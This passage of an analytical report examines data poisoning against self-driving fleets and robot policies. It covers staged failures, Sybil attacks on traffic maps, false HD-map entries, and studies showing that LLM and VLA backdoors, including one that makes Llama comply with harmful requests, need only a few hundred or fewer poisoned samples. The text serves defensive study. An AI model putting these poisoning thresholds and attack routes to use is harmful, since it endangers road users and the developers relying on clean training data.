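Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, tested mixing selection criteria as a simple defence. Their classifier learned to tell handwritten fives from sixes while an attacker kept adding ambiguous digits to the pool from which training examples were chosen. Choosing only the most uncertain digits worked best without an attack but worst with one. With purely random choice, the classifier withstood the attack but learned less well when there was none. The mixed method sometimes chose the most uncertain digit and otherwise chose the one whose label should improve the classifier most. With this method, the classifier learned quickly despite the attack, especially when the second criterion was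 used three times out of four. Changing the proportions made little difference when there was no attack.

The result is more impressive because the attacker knew the classifier and all its data. But the classifier was small and linear, and could learn nearly everything it needed from a few hundred ordinary digits. Fleet developers select clips because their models do not learn enough from ordinary driving, so mixing in ordinary clips will probably reduce learning more than it did in this test.

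### Failure-guided retrieval in the 96-robot system

Selection continues after a recording reaches the developer. In the 96-robot system, each failed attempt sends training back to similar moments in the stored successes. To find them, the software compares the camera images and joint positions leading up to the failure with those in every success, allowing for differences in speed. It leaves out the last third of a second, which may show only the aftermath, and adds a second of recording on each side of every match. It then raises the priority w of the actions in those stretches:

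w ← 0.88 · w + overlap

where overlap is the fraction of a short sequence of actions that lies inside the retrieved stretches. Training samples each sequence in proportion to its w. A single boost loses half its size after five or six more retrievals, but a recurring failure keeps renewing it.

With 16 robots packing phones, the policy succeeded in 86.7% of trials with retrieval and 64.2% when training sampled the successes evenly. The starting policy had succeeded in 79.2%, so even sampling made the robots worse although they trained only on successes.

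Staged failures might redirect this practice, but this is untested and inferred from the design. Someone who keeps spoiling the same step of a task, perhaps by nudging a box, would produce real failures with correct labels. If the system retrieves about the same amount of recording for each failure, the share of extra practice devoted to staged failures would roughly match their share of all failures. With 200 ordinary failures and 50 staged ones, that share would be 20%. Once the policy has improved and ordinary failures have dropped to 20, the same 50 staged ones would raise it to 71%.

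The robots would still copy only actions from attempts marked as successes, so staged failures alone couldn't teach them a harmful movement. More likely, the policy would be trained too much on one step and get worse at others. An attacker who had also planted a false success could use similar failures to make it come up more often in training.

### Obstacles for an outsider

An outsider doesn't know whether a car uploaded the scene, and the upload rules may change before the next attempt. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) proposes a system in which staff describe the data they need in ordinary language and a language model writes the upload rule, which would make frequent changes easy. But the rules have to run on a car's limited hardware, which favours simple conditions that are easier to guess.

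Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, accept the usual argument that secrecy is an unreliable defence, though they think an attacker is less likely to know about a separate detector than about the model. For a fleet, secrecy probably protects best against attacks that need a finely tuned image, and much less against someone who can simply cause hard braking.

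Upload limits and later selection reduce the number of staged clips, but they reduce the share of staged clips only if they remove those clips at a higher rate than others. *AXE* (2026), a system for a driving challenge, selected 1,400 of 9,924 clips, partly by attributes such as hard braking. If a developer kept the same proportion of the 10,000 uploads in the example without favouring any kind of clip, about seven of the roughly 1,400 remaining clips would be staged, which is still 0.5%. A preference for hard braking could raise the share again.

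Deduplication, which removes near-copies, is more useful. If it cut the 50 staged clips to five, their share would fall to about 0.05%. Developers also have another reason to deduplicate, since Reis and colleagues note that many similar examples can make a model fit its training data too closely. To get past it, an attacker would have to vary everything in the clips except the cue. That takes more work, but the variety might also help the model learn the cue.

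Human review is good at catching wrong labels, but it offers little protection against poisoned data that is correctly labelled. In *Double-Cross Attacks*, Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021) sent subtly altered images through a commercial labelling service, using their own model as the target. Every altered image passed the service's default selection, and 98.1% received the label the attacker wanted, close to the 99.1% of clean images that were labelled correctly. The labellers were right to apply the labels the attacker wanted, because those labels accurately described the altered images.

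Even a clip that reviewers judge to be a false alarm may be used for training. In *Beyond the Beep*, the team deliberately kept convincing false alarms as examples of harmless scenes. A staged near-miss that annotators correctly judged harmless could enter the data this way and might make the model less sensitive to similar scenes. Many clips may get no review at all. Carlini (2021) points out in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* that unlabelled data is useful because people check it less, and shows that an attacker can exploit this.

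### Random samples and quotas

A developer can also limit how much any one rule, car or place contributes. The table applies three such limits to the example of 50 staged clips among 10,000 uploads, assuming other clips fill any open slots.

| Limit | Staged clips left | Where it fails | Cost in rare events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose half the uploads at random | About 25 | The other half still favours staged scenes | Up to half of them, unless the fleet uploads more |
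| At most two clips per car | 2 if one car supplied all 50 | A bystander can stage scenes for 50 different cars | Cars that often meet ice, animals or roadworks contribute less |
| At most two clips per place | 2 if all 50 came from one junction | An owner can drive to other places | Dangerous junctions contribute less |

Random sampling removes real rare events in the same proportion as staged ones. *TriDrive* (2026), a paper on driver monitoring, gives an idea of how many real events would be lost. Its team chose clips for human raters mostly from moments when three warning systems disagreed, with a limit per driver, and added a sample of quiet moments. An event worth rating appeared in 48 of the 159 disagreement clips (30%) and 5 of the 40 quiet ones (12.5%). At those rates, 10,000 disagreement clips would contain about 3,000 events, while an even mixture of disagreement and quiet clips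 would contain about 2,100. The mixture would lose close to half of the events that almost never occur in quiet driving.

Quotas discard less useful data when rare events are spread widely, but they can still remove clips a developer wants. For example, a limit per place would drop most of the takeovers outside a school where children run out from behind the bins. The developer could make the limits flexible and let a person approve extra clips from such a place, though an attacker's clips might look just as useful. Limiting clips per car as well as per place would at least force an attacker to involve many cars in many places.

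None of these limits is likely to recover the 200 uneventful passes behind the trailer. If the fleet chose 5,000 of 10 million clips at random, the chance of getting even one of those passes would be about 10%. A temporary rule to upload clips of the trailer, whether or not anyone brakes, would be better. The extra clips would leave less room for other rare scenes, but they would show the network how drivers normally behave behind such a trailer.

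## False traffic and map reports

A false entry in a shared map can affect other machines without retraining, whereas the attacks described so far have to survive training first. Each machine looks up its current location in the map, so a false lane edge changes behaviour only at that spot, unlike a change to a policy's parameters, which the policy applies everywhere. The false edge can reach every car that reads the map within minutes, but the developer can delete it.

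A false entry poisons the map, but it acts as an evasion attack on the policy, and the attacker does not have to stage it in front of each car.

### How a fleet agrees on a map

Many self-driving systems use a high-definition (HD) map, which gives the positions of lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings to within centimetres. Surveying roads by hand is expensive and the maps soon go out of date, so companies increasingly have cars build the map from their own sensor data. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu et al., 2025) lists Mobileye, XPeng, Li Auto, TomTom and Baidu Maps among the firms that have adopted this technique.

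A single car sees only part of a road, and a lorry may block some of its view. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) describes the usual steps for combining these partial views. The cars collect data, and software extracts features such as signs, compares them with the existing map and merges the observations into an update. An obvious safeguard is to accept a change only after enough cars have reported it.

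Developers can also weigh the quality of each report. *CleanMAP* (Shaw, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a multimodal language model to score the local maps that cars produce. Merging the three highest-scoring maps gave an average error of 0.28 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for the baseline. The scoring checks for blur, bad weather and worn lane markings. A dishonest contributor could send a false map with none of these faults, and if two such maps were among the three chosen, they would supply most of the merged map.

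### Software-made vehicles on Waze

The best-documented attacks are on traffic maps. Waze is a navigation app that estimates traffic from its users' phones and accepts their reports of accidents and hazards. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (Ben Sinai, 2014) presented what it describes as the first Sybil attack on such a service. In a Sybil attack, one attacker creates many fake identities to gain more influence than one participant should have. The attack on Waze used ordinary copies of the app, so making the app's communications more secure would not have stopped it.

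Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, a different team from the one that trained the 16 robots, studied how far such attacks could go. They worked on empty rural roads in the early hours and stopped if a real user came near. On an empty road, one slow virtual car was always enough to make Waze show a jam. To find out what happened when reports conflicted, they sent groups of slow and fast virtual cars past the same place and inferred this formula from the speeds that Waze displayed:

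displayed speed = (v_major · N_major + v_avg · N_minor) / (N_major + N_minor)

N_major and N_minor are the numbers of cars in the larger and smaller groups, v_major is the speed of the larger group, and v_avg is the plain average over all the cars. Suppose five cars pass on a highway, the real ones at 65 mph and the fake ones at 10 mph. The formula gives 56 mph if two of the cars are fake and 19 mph if three are, which is well below the 40 mph at which Waze then marked a highway as congested. Compared with a plain average, the majority-weighted average reduces the effect of fake cars when they are in the minority but magnifies it when they outnumber the real ones.

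By replacing the virtual phones with simple scripts, the team simulated 1,000 vehicles from one server and kept a false jam on the map of a remote Texas highway for most of an hour. In other tests, Waze rerouted a test user around a false jam. False accident reports, but not false jams, also appeared on Google Maps, which takes some reports from Waze.

The team could also use the scripts to spy on people, because Waze showed each user the positions of others nearby without checking that the user was really in the area. On two simulated drives, the team captured 35 of the 38 positions that its own target vehicle reported.

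These experiments show that Waze could not reliably verify that an account belonged to a real phone, or that a phone was at its reported location. Waze later changed its registration process and began to use information from phone carriers, according to slides by Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues (2015) that share the 2014 paper's title. They report that their attack no longer seemed to work about a year after the paper's publication, at least on the small scale they had tried. The 2016 version of Wang and colleagues' paper describes an app update that reports a phone's position only while its user is driving and hides the start and end of each trip. According to the security company Sophos, Waze also said that it had added safeguards against tracking, and that no similar attack had affected people without their knowledge.

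Most of the later changes protect users' privacy more than the accuracy of the traffic map. In *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation*, Papadimitratos (2025) still describes such navigation services as vulnerable to fake devices that report nonexistent congestion.

### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

In *Google Maps Hacks* (2020), the artist Simon Weckert describes pulling 99 smartphones through Berlin in a handcart, which turned a green street red on Google Maps. Each phone had its own Google account and SIM card, according to Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), so checking the accounts with phone carriers would not have exposed the trick. The phones really were moving slowly along the street, and only the conclusion that they were 99 cars in a jam was false.

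The evidence is mainly Weckert's own account and video, though Android Authority reports that others repeated the trick, in one case with as few as 20 phones. The trick was also fragile. In 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams*, Weckert says that the cart had to keep moving, often up and down the same street, and that the jam vanished when a car using Google Maps drove past.

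One car apparently influenced the map more than 99 phones did. This makes physical sense, because phones can move slowly on an open road, but a car can't drive at normal speed through a jam. However, a map that always trusted the fastest vehicle would let an attacker hide a real jam with a single fake car. Google replied that it could distinguish cars from motorcycles in several countries but could not yet identify wagons, and it did not announce a specific fix.

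### False witnesses and truthful ones

Suppose a map accepts a new speed-limit sign once k = 5 cars have reported it, and a car imagines such a sign on one pass in 100. (The numbers in this example are invented.) If the cars make their mistakes independently, the chance that five cars in a row all imagine the sign is

0.01⁵ = 1 in 10 billion

Voting therefore protects well against honest mistakes, but an attacker who controls five identities can send five reports. Raising k to 50 forces the attacker to obtain 45 more identities, which would be expensive with real cars but costs almost nothing with the scripts that Wang and colleagues used.

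Suppose an attacker puts up a false speed-limit sign beside a road where 40 fleet cars pass every hour, and nine in ten recognise it. It takes about six passing cars to produce five reports and about 56 to produce 50, so raising the threshold k from 5 to 50 reports delays the false entry from about 8 minutes to about 83. The attacker needs no identities, because honest cars supply every report. Voting fails because the sign really is there and the cars report it accurately. A higher k also delays the map's response to genuine roadworks. The map can correct itself after someone removes the sign and enough cars have passed without seeing it.

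Honest cars can also all be wrong at once, because cars with the same network tend to make the same mistakes. Lou and colleagues tested networks that draw a local map from a car's cameras and found that the networks tend to draw roads as symmetric. Without any interference, one network drew 60 of 100 asymmetric scenes, such as forks, as symmetric. The team caused this kind of error in five real asymmetric scenes with a flashlight or a printed patch at the roadside. In tests on recorded data, the false straight edges made the planned route unreachable in up to 44% of scenes.

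*TwinIR* (2026) describes a similar attack that uses near-infrared light. Cameras can detect this light but people can't see it, so a driver or passer-by would have little reason to report the attack.

Both attacks target the map a car builds for itself. Lou and colleagues warn that uploading such a map could corrupt the shared one and mislead every vehicle that relies on it, but their experiments measured only the effect on a single car's map and planned route. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have put a false road feature into a fleet's shared HD map. The attackers also choose the light's position for a particular scene and set of cameras. An attacker would need to fool at least k cars in the same way, but nobody seems to have measured how many different cars one light would fool.

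### Devices that vouch for having met

Fake identities are a problem even where vehicles have official credentials. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) warns that an attacker could clone credentials, or keep using cancelled ones until every car has been notified. The attacker could then use phantom vehicles to report a fake traffic jam or drown out honest reports of a real hazard. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) addresses how to trace such phantoms to the physical vehicle that created them. Deng and colleagues add that an attacker could intercept and alter a genuine car's map update. A digital signature would reveal the alteration, but not whether the original report was true.

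Wang and colleagues propose having devices prove that they have met, which a script can't easily do. The server has one phone broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi, and a nearby phone sends the code back to the server to prove that it is close. In highway tests, this worked 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

Over months, these meetings form a network. The server starts with a few devices or places that it trusts, such as public Wi-Fi points at known addresses. Trust then spreads over a few rounds, in which each device divides its trust among its contacts according to how often they have met. Finally, the server divides each device's trust by its number of contacts, weighted in the same way. Fake vehicles can vouch for one another without limit, but they receive outside trust only through the attacker's real phones.

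The team simulated 10,000 honest devices and 1,000 fake ones. If the attacker had one real phone, a randomly chosen fake ranked below a randomly chosen honest device more than 98% of the time, even after the phone had recorded 50,000 meetings. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones on the road to make the ranking no better than guessing. Smaller groups of fakes were harder to find. With 20 fake vehicles, a fake ranked below an honest device 90% of the time, and 20 would be more than enough to outweigh the real traffic on a quiet road.

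The simulation used an artificial network of meetings, and Wang and colleagues caution that results may differ in real cities. The server also needs a cutoff for rejecting devices. If it rejected the lowest-ranked 10% of those 11,000 devices, it would reject 100 honest ones even if the ranking were perfect. These would probably include new cars and cars in remote places, because both have met few others. The remote cars may also be the only ones sending honest reports from their roads.

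Proof of a meeting doesn't help if the devices really are on the road, so a map service would need other evidence as well:

| Source of the false entry | Would the devices pass a co-location test? | What else might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts | No, unless the attacker also takes many real phones out on the road | Carrier records, or hundreds of vehicles behind one internet address |
| A cart of phones | Yes | Dozens of devices that always move together |
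| A false road sign | Yes | The road authority's own records |
| A light that deceives cameras | Yes | Cars with different sensors or mapping software |

### When a map error enters the training data

A developer can delete a false entry from the map, but by then it may have affected the fleet's recordings, most simply by changing where cars go. Slides by Ben Sinai and colleagues list making people drive past a chosen restaurant or sign as one possible use of a false traffic jam. A false jam could in principle also send more fleet cars past a staged scene, although nobody seems to have tested this.

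A recording can also include a false entry as part of the policy's input. If the map shows a lane that doesn't exist and the driver steers correctly, training on the clip teaches the policy to rely less on the map at that point. Many such clips might make the policy too ready to ignore correct entries, but that would take far more than one false lane.

False map entries do more direct damage if the map supplies the training labels. A network that draws maps learns from camera images paired with a map of the same place, which serves as the correct answer. Annotating these maps by hand is slow and costly, so a developer may take the labels from the fleet's shared map instead. Every recording from a place with a false entry then gets a wrong label, even if the attacker had no part in making it.

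Labels of this kind could also preserve errors that no attacker caused. If cars tend to map forks as straight roads and the fleet merges their maps, the next network trains on a map with the same error. Lou and colleagues made their networks more accurate and harder to attack by training them further on asymmetric scenes. This fix requires correct maps of those scenes, which a biased fleet could not supply by itself.

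Suppose a false lane edge stays on the map for ten days, and 400 clips recorded there enter the training set with labels taken from the map. Deleting the false edge corrects the map for later cars, but the 400 labels stay wrong, and so do the parameters the network learned from them. To fix both, the developer has to relabel the clips and retrain the network. The developer can find the affected clips quickly only if each label includes the map version it came from.

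## How much poisoned data is enough

Whether 400 wrong map labels or ten staged takeovers can do harm among a million clips depends on how a poison's effect changes as honest data grows. One hypothesis is that the attacker needs a fixed share of the data. If 5 poisoned recordings are enough among 500, the attacker would need 500 among 50,000. The other hypothesis is that the attacker needs a roughly fixed number of examples, so five recordings would still be enough among 50,000. A bigger fleet would then be no safer, and might be easier to attack because it would offer more chances to insert those five recordings.

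Most poisoning studies report the share of data that was poisoned and use only one dataset size, so their results can't distinguish between the two hypotheses. The best evidence comes from research on language models.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

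Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a made-up trigger word and then random gibberish. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger word and behave normally otherwise. This backdoor is fairly harmless, but the team could measure it without further training. They used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

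The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and perplexity rose by more than 200, but it worked at none with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attacker had needed to poison the same share of the text for every model as for the smallest, the largest would have required about 5,400 documents.

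The models grew along with the datasets, which complicates the result. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, so the extra clean text may have weakened the backdoor while the larger models learned it more readily. For any one model size, the amount of text varied only fourfold.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned training samples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success at any point in training depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on so far, and hardly at all on the amount of clean text between them.

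### A hundredfold more honest data

The paper's fine-tuning experiments test the two hypotheses most clearly, because the model stayed the same while the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In one set, Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

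In another set, the trigger made the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The team fitted a formula to the results:

success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. With 30 poisoned examples, the formula gives 80% for a dataset of 1,000 and 76% for one of 100,000. Adding three or four more poisoned examples to the larger dataset would make up the difference. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well, so this one is unreliable for datasets outside the range they tested.

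The training settings mattered more than the amount of honest data. With 1,000 examples in the German experiment, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the team lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. A count such as 250 therefore applies only to a particular model, behaviour and training method.

Clean data could also undo the attack. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Examples that opposed the planted behaviour worked faster. In GPT-3.5 models poisoned with 90 or 180 examples, further training on about 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate to below 30%. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and did not show that a backdoor from pretraining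 would survive realistic safety training. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but suggests that the number needed can be much higher. The researchers taught a model that operates software tools to take an extra, hidden action when a cue is present. They varied the numbers of poisoned and honest examples separately over 161 training runs. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. This partly replicates the earlier result, though the amount of honest data varied only fourfold. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates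 between 23% and 99.7%.

The share of poisoned data still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Among models that learned the backdoor, 20 of the 27 trained on more poisoned than honest examples also misbehaved in more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 5 of the other 36. Honest examples teach the model when not to misbehave, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden needs them.

*Phantom Transfer* (2026), which studies another kind of fine-tuning attack, reports that mixing in clean data can weaken the attack if the defender has enough trusted data. This is a counterexample to the rule that only the number of poisoned examples matters.

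### Why a backdoor is harder to dilute than a habit

The difference comes from how much honest data contradicts the poison. Suppose P poisoned recordings pair a cue with the attacker's action, and the cue also occurs naturally in a fraction q of N honest recordings, where people act normally. Among all the recordings that contain the cue, the attacker's share is

P / (P + q · N)

This is the earlier trailer calculation in general form. The table shows how the poisoned share of a dataset changes with the dataset's size when 50 recordings are poisoned. All the numbers are invented.

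| Cue | Natural frequency q | Attacker's share with 1 million honest recordings | With 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up object | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| An unusual trailer | 1 in 100,000 | 83% | 5% |
| An ordinary junction | 1 in 10 | 0.05% | 0.0005% |

The count hypothesis fits a cue that never occurs naturally, because no amount of added honest data will show the right response to it. The other two cues also occur in honest data, so the attacker's share of the examples containing them falls as the dataset grows. If the dataset grows a hundredfold, the attacker needs a hundred times as many recordings to keep that share constant. Both hypotheses can therefore be right, for different attacks. An attack can fail even when the attacker supplies every example of the cue. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were not enough, although presumably no honest text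 contained the made-up word.

Trying to change everyday behaviour resembles the case in the last row. To make cars brake late at ordinary junctions, an attacker has to outweigh the data from all the drivers who brake on time. A backdoor adds an exception without changing what the model learns from those drivers. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors, notes that models generally learn poisoned examples more easily than honest ones. A single reliable cue is easier to learn than all the factors that normally determine the right answer.

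Research on general degradation fits this picture. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text of language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage Δ followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

C and a are constants fitted to the results. If a were 1, diluting the poison a hundredfold would reduce the damage a hundredfold. The paper proves that a should normally be 2 when the training loss changes smoothly with the poisoned share, in which case the same dilution would reduce the damage 10,000-fold. In the actual training runs, a was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. An attacker who wants to make a whole fleet drive worse therefore has good reason to consider what share of the data is poisoned, while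 one who wants to plant a hidden exception may only need to consider the number of poisoned examples.

### One per cent of a small robot dataset

Robot studies often report low poisoning rates, but their datasets are so small that the rates correspond to a handful of recordings.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an extra object in the scene as the backdoor trigger. When the object appears, the robot is meant to ignore its instruction, pick up the object and place it where the attacker has chosen. In the best-known result, from a simulated set of tabletop tasks, 1% of the demonstrations (5 of 500) were poisoned. The vision-language-action model then completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of trials with the trigger, and its own task in 95.2% of trials without it.

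The attacker in this study also runs the training. They use the model's internals to adjust the trigger object's look, size and position, and they train separate sets of parameters on honest and poisoned demonstrations before merging the two sets. The attack's success rate was 68.8% with the adjusted object but ordinary shared training, and 20.4% with the separate training but an unadjusted object. Two older attacks, which use a fixed trigger and ordinary mixed training, reached only 7.6% and 14.8% with the same five demonstrations. The older attacks' results are closer to what a dishonest data supplier could achieve, since a supplier doesn't control the training.

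The older attacks were much better at causing failure. When the trigger was present, the robot failed its own task in 93.6% of trials with one attack and 87.4% with the other, compared with 5.6% for a clean model. It nearly always moved towards the trigger object but then often failed to lift it, let go of it or place it properly. Five demonstrations were enough to distract the robot but rarely enough to teach it a whole new task, so the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs depends heavily on which of these the attacker wants.

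Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, used even fewer poisoned recordings. They trained SmolVLA, a small open-source VLA, on a real arm that had to place a Lego brick on a black square. They added one or three poisoned episodes to 320 clean ones. In the poisoned episodes, a made-up trigger word preceded the instruction, and the recorded action was always the same pose. One poisoned episode lowered the success rate with the trigger word to 6.7%. Three lowered it to zero, and the arm locked into the planted pose.

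With the trigger word in its instruction, the robot trained on one poisoned episode succeeded in 6.7% of trials, compared with 27.8% for the unpoisoned model, or about 6 and 25 successes in 90 trials. Comparing the 6.7% with the robot's success rate of about 50% without the word overstates the poison's effect, because the unpoisoned model also did worse when the word was present. The robot hadn't learned the planted pose from one episode. It still moved roughly as it should but rarely finished the task. Bühler and Schutera trained one model for each amount of poison, so some of the difference could come from chance in training, as in the four runs that differed only in their random seed.

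| Experiment | Share of episodes | Number of episodes | Result with the trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, simulation | 1% | 5 of 500 | Attacker's task completed in 86.4% of trials |
| Huang and colleagues, real arm | 1% | 8 of 808, or 2 for each of four tasks | Attacker's task completed in 57.5% of trials |
| Bühler and Schutera, real arm | 0.3% | 1 of 321 | Success at the robot's own task down from 27.8% to 6.7% |
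| Bühler and Schutera, real arm | 0.9% | 3 of 323 | Success at the robot's own task down from 27.8% to 0% |

Such small amounts are unusual in this field. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) also attacks SmolVLA, but poisons 20% of the data by default, and the four other methods it compares against use between 2% and 20%. In a dataset of 320 episodes, 20% would be 64 episodes.

No robot study appears to have varied the size of the dataset enough to separate the two hypotheses. Bühler and Schutera point out this gap. They estimate that poisoning 1% of a community robot data collection that contained 22,900 episodes would take about 230 episodes. That estimate assumes an attack needs a fixed share of the data. Under the count hypothesis, three episodes would still be enough, and they leave open which hypothesis is right. Varying the poisoning rate doesn't separate the hypotheses if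 the dataset stays the same, because the share and the count then rise together. The billboard and racing-game experiments have this limitation, as does *CIS-BA*, where attacks on an object detector stopped improving once the rate passed 0.9%.

A useful experiment would mix the same five poisoned demonstrations with 500, 5,000 and 50,000 clean ones, and repeat each run with several random seeds. It would also have to control how often the model sees each demonstration, because this matters a great deal.

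### From documents to clips

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their models on each poisoned example only once, but robot training goes over the same recordings many times. In Huang and colleagues' tests of the older attacks, training drew 8 samples for each of 50,000 updates, or 400,000 in total. If the demonstrations were about equally long, the five poisoned ones supplied roughly 4,000 of those samples. The model was therefore exposed to the cue thousands of times, though many of those exposures were nearly identical.

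If the dataset grew to 50,000 demonstrations while the number of updates stayed the same, the five poisoned ones would be drawn only about 40 times in total. To get back to 4,000 draws, the attacker would need 500 poisoned demonstrations, which is again 1% of the dataset. So the attacker may need to poison a fixed share of the recordings even if the number of exposures needed to affect the robot policy is fixed. If the developer trained for longer as the data grew, or gave extra weight to corrections or difficult clips, the number of poisoned recordings needed would be closer to constant.

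An outsider also has to get the recordings into the training set. Anthropic notes that access to training data, more than the number of examples, was already the main limit on attackers. If one staged scene in 200 reaches the training set, the hypothetical rate used earlier, an attacker would have to stage 50,000 scenes to place 250 clips. The attackers in the text and robot studies also wrote both the cue and the response. A bystander can seldom control the response, and clean-label backdoors, in which the attacker doesn't alter the labels, typically need more examples.

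The assumption that no honest data contradicts the poison is more likely to hold for text than for driving. Nobody writes a made-up word by accident, but fleet cars encounter other people's trailers, signs and cones all the time. Even a cue that occurs in one of every 100,000 clips would appear in about 1,000 clips out of 100 million. Honest data may also interfere with the poison when it doesn't contain the cue. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, updates from honest and poisoned demonstrations pushed the shared parameters in conflicting directions about 68% of the time. Their robot used the same parameters to pick up the right object and the wrong one, and the honest demonstrations kept reinforcing the right choice.

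Fleet training also differs from these experiments in that it may combine imitation with reinforcement learning, and it keeps adding new data after the poison has arrived. A backdoor might fade, as it did in Llama, if the developer trains each new version mainly on recent recordings, but if old recordings stay in the training data, each version learns the backdoor again. The evidence from robots is less reassuring than the text results. Huang and colleagues' backdoor still succeeded in 73.4% of trials after 5,000 further training steps on clean demonstrations, though the attacker had built it into the model with special training.

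Finally, a camera's view of an object varies, whereas a written trigger is the same every time. The drop from 86.4% to 20.4% when Huang and colleagues used an unadjusted object suggests that an everyday object can be a poor trigger, even in a simulator. Triggers that require several conditions at once may be even harder to implant. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested text triggers that worked only when several phrases appeared together. The more phrases a trigger required, the more poisoned examples the models needed. Even with 10,000 poisoned examples, some runs failed when the trigger required nine phrases, and most failed when it required ten. A cue such as "this trailer, in rain, before a left-hand bend" also combines several conditions, although road conditions are only loosely comparable to phrases.

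Bühler and Schutera put their trigger word only at the start of the instruction during training, but it worked just as well in the middle or at the end. The cone tests on real roads suggest that a physical cue can also tolerate some variation. Nobody has measured how many real clips of a real object it would take to poison a driving policy.

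## Who might try, and what earlier attempts show

To poison a driving policy, a person needs a motive, a way to influence what the cars record, and enough knowledge of how the policy is trained to expect the attempt to have an effect. Many people have attacked the driverless taxis that companies such as Waymo run in American cities, and anyone on a pavement can get in front of the cars' cameras. But no published account of these attacks describes an attacker trying to influence training.

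### Cones, eggs and fire

In the summer of 2023, an activist group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis in San Francisco. The car would stop until somebody took the cone away. The group opposed a plan to let Waymo and its rival Cruise expand in the city, and it posted videos showing others how to disable the cars with cones.

Other attacks were more violent. A man with a hatchet chased several Cruise taxis around San Francisco, sometimes with passengers inside, according to Fortune (2025). In June 2025, people sprayed graffiti on Waymo cars in Los Angeles and set some on fire during protests against immigration raids, according to the local news site SFist. SFist also reports that in January 2026, a man punched the windows of a Waymo in San Francisco for six minutes and shouted at the three people inside for "giving money to a robot". Waymo's support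 staff told them to stay in the car, which drove off by itself once the man had moved far enough away.

World Journal's *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗*, which relays a San Francisco Chronicle report, describes a worse experience for a passenger in another Waymo at about 3:30 a.m. on 9 May. A man held the car's front bumper at a traffic light, which kept it from moving, and then he and a second man beat the windscreen until it cracked. A remote assistant noticed that the car was stuck and called the police, but told the passenger that the car couldn't move because something was blocking it.

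The most persistent attacker was a man in Denver. After Waymo began offering rides there in September 2026, he repeatedly stopped his Toyota Corolla in front of its cars, put cones around them and threw eggs. The headline of Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* says he did this more than 30 times, while a Waymo investigator cited in the police report it quotes gives the number as "approximately 30 recorded incidents". Waymo wanted charges in seven of them. Prosecutors saw no crime because the eggs had done no damage, but later said they were collecting evidence of possible damage. Nobody has established his motive. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) points out that the Corolla's registered owner is a company that provides cars for Lyft drivers, who compete with Waymo for passengers. This is weak evidence that he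 resented losing income to Waymo.

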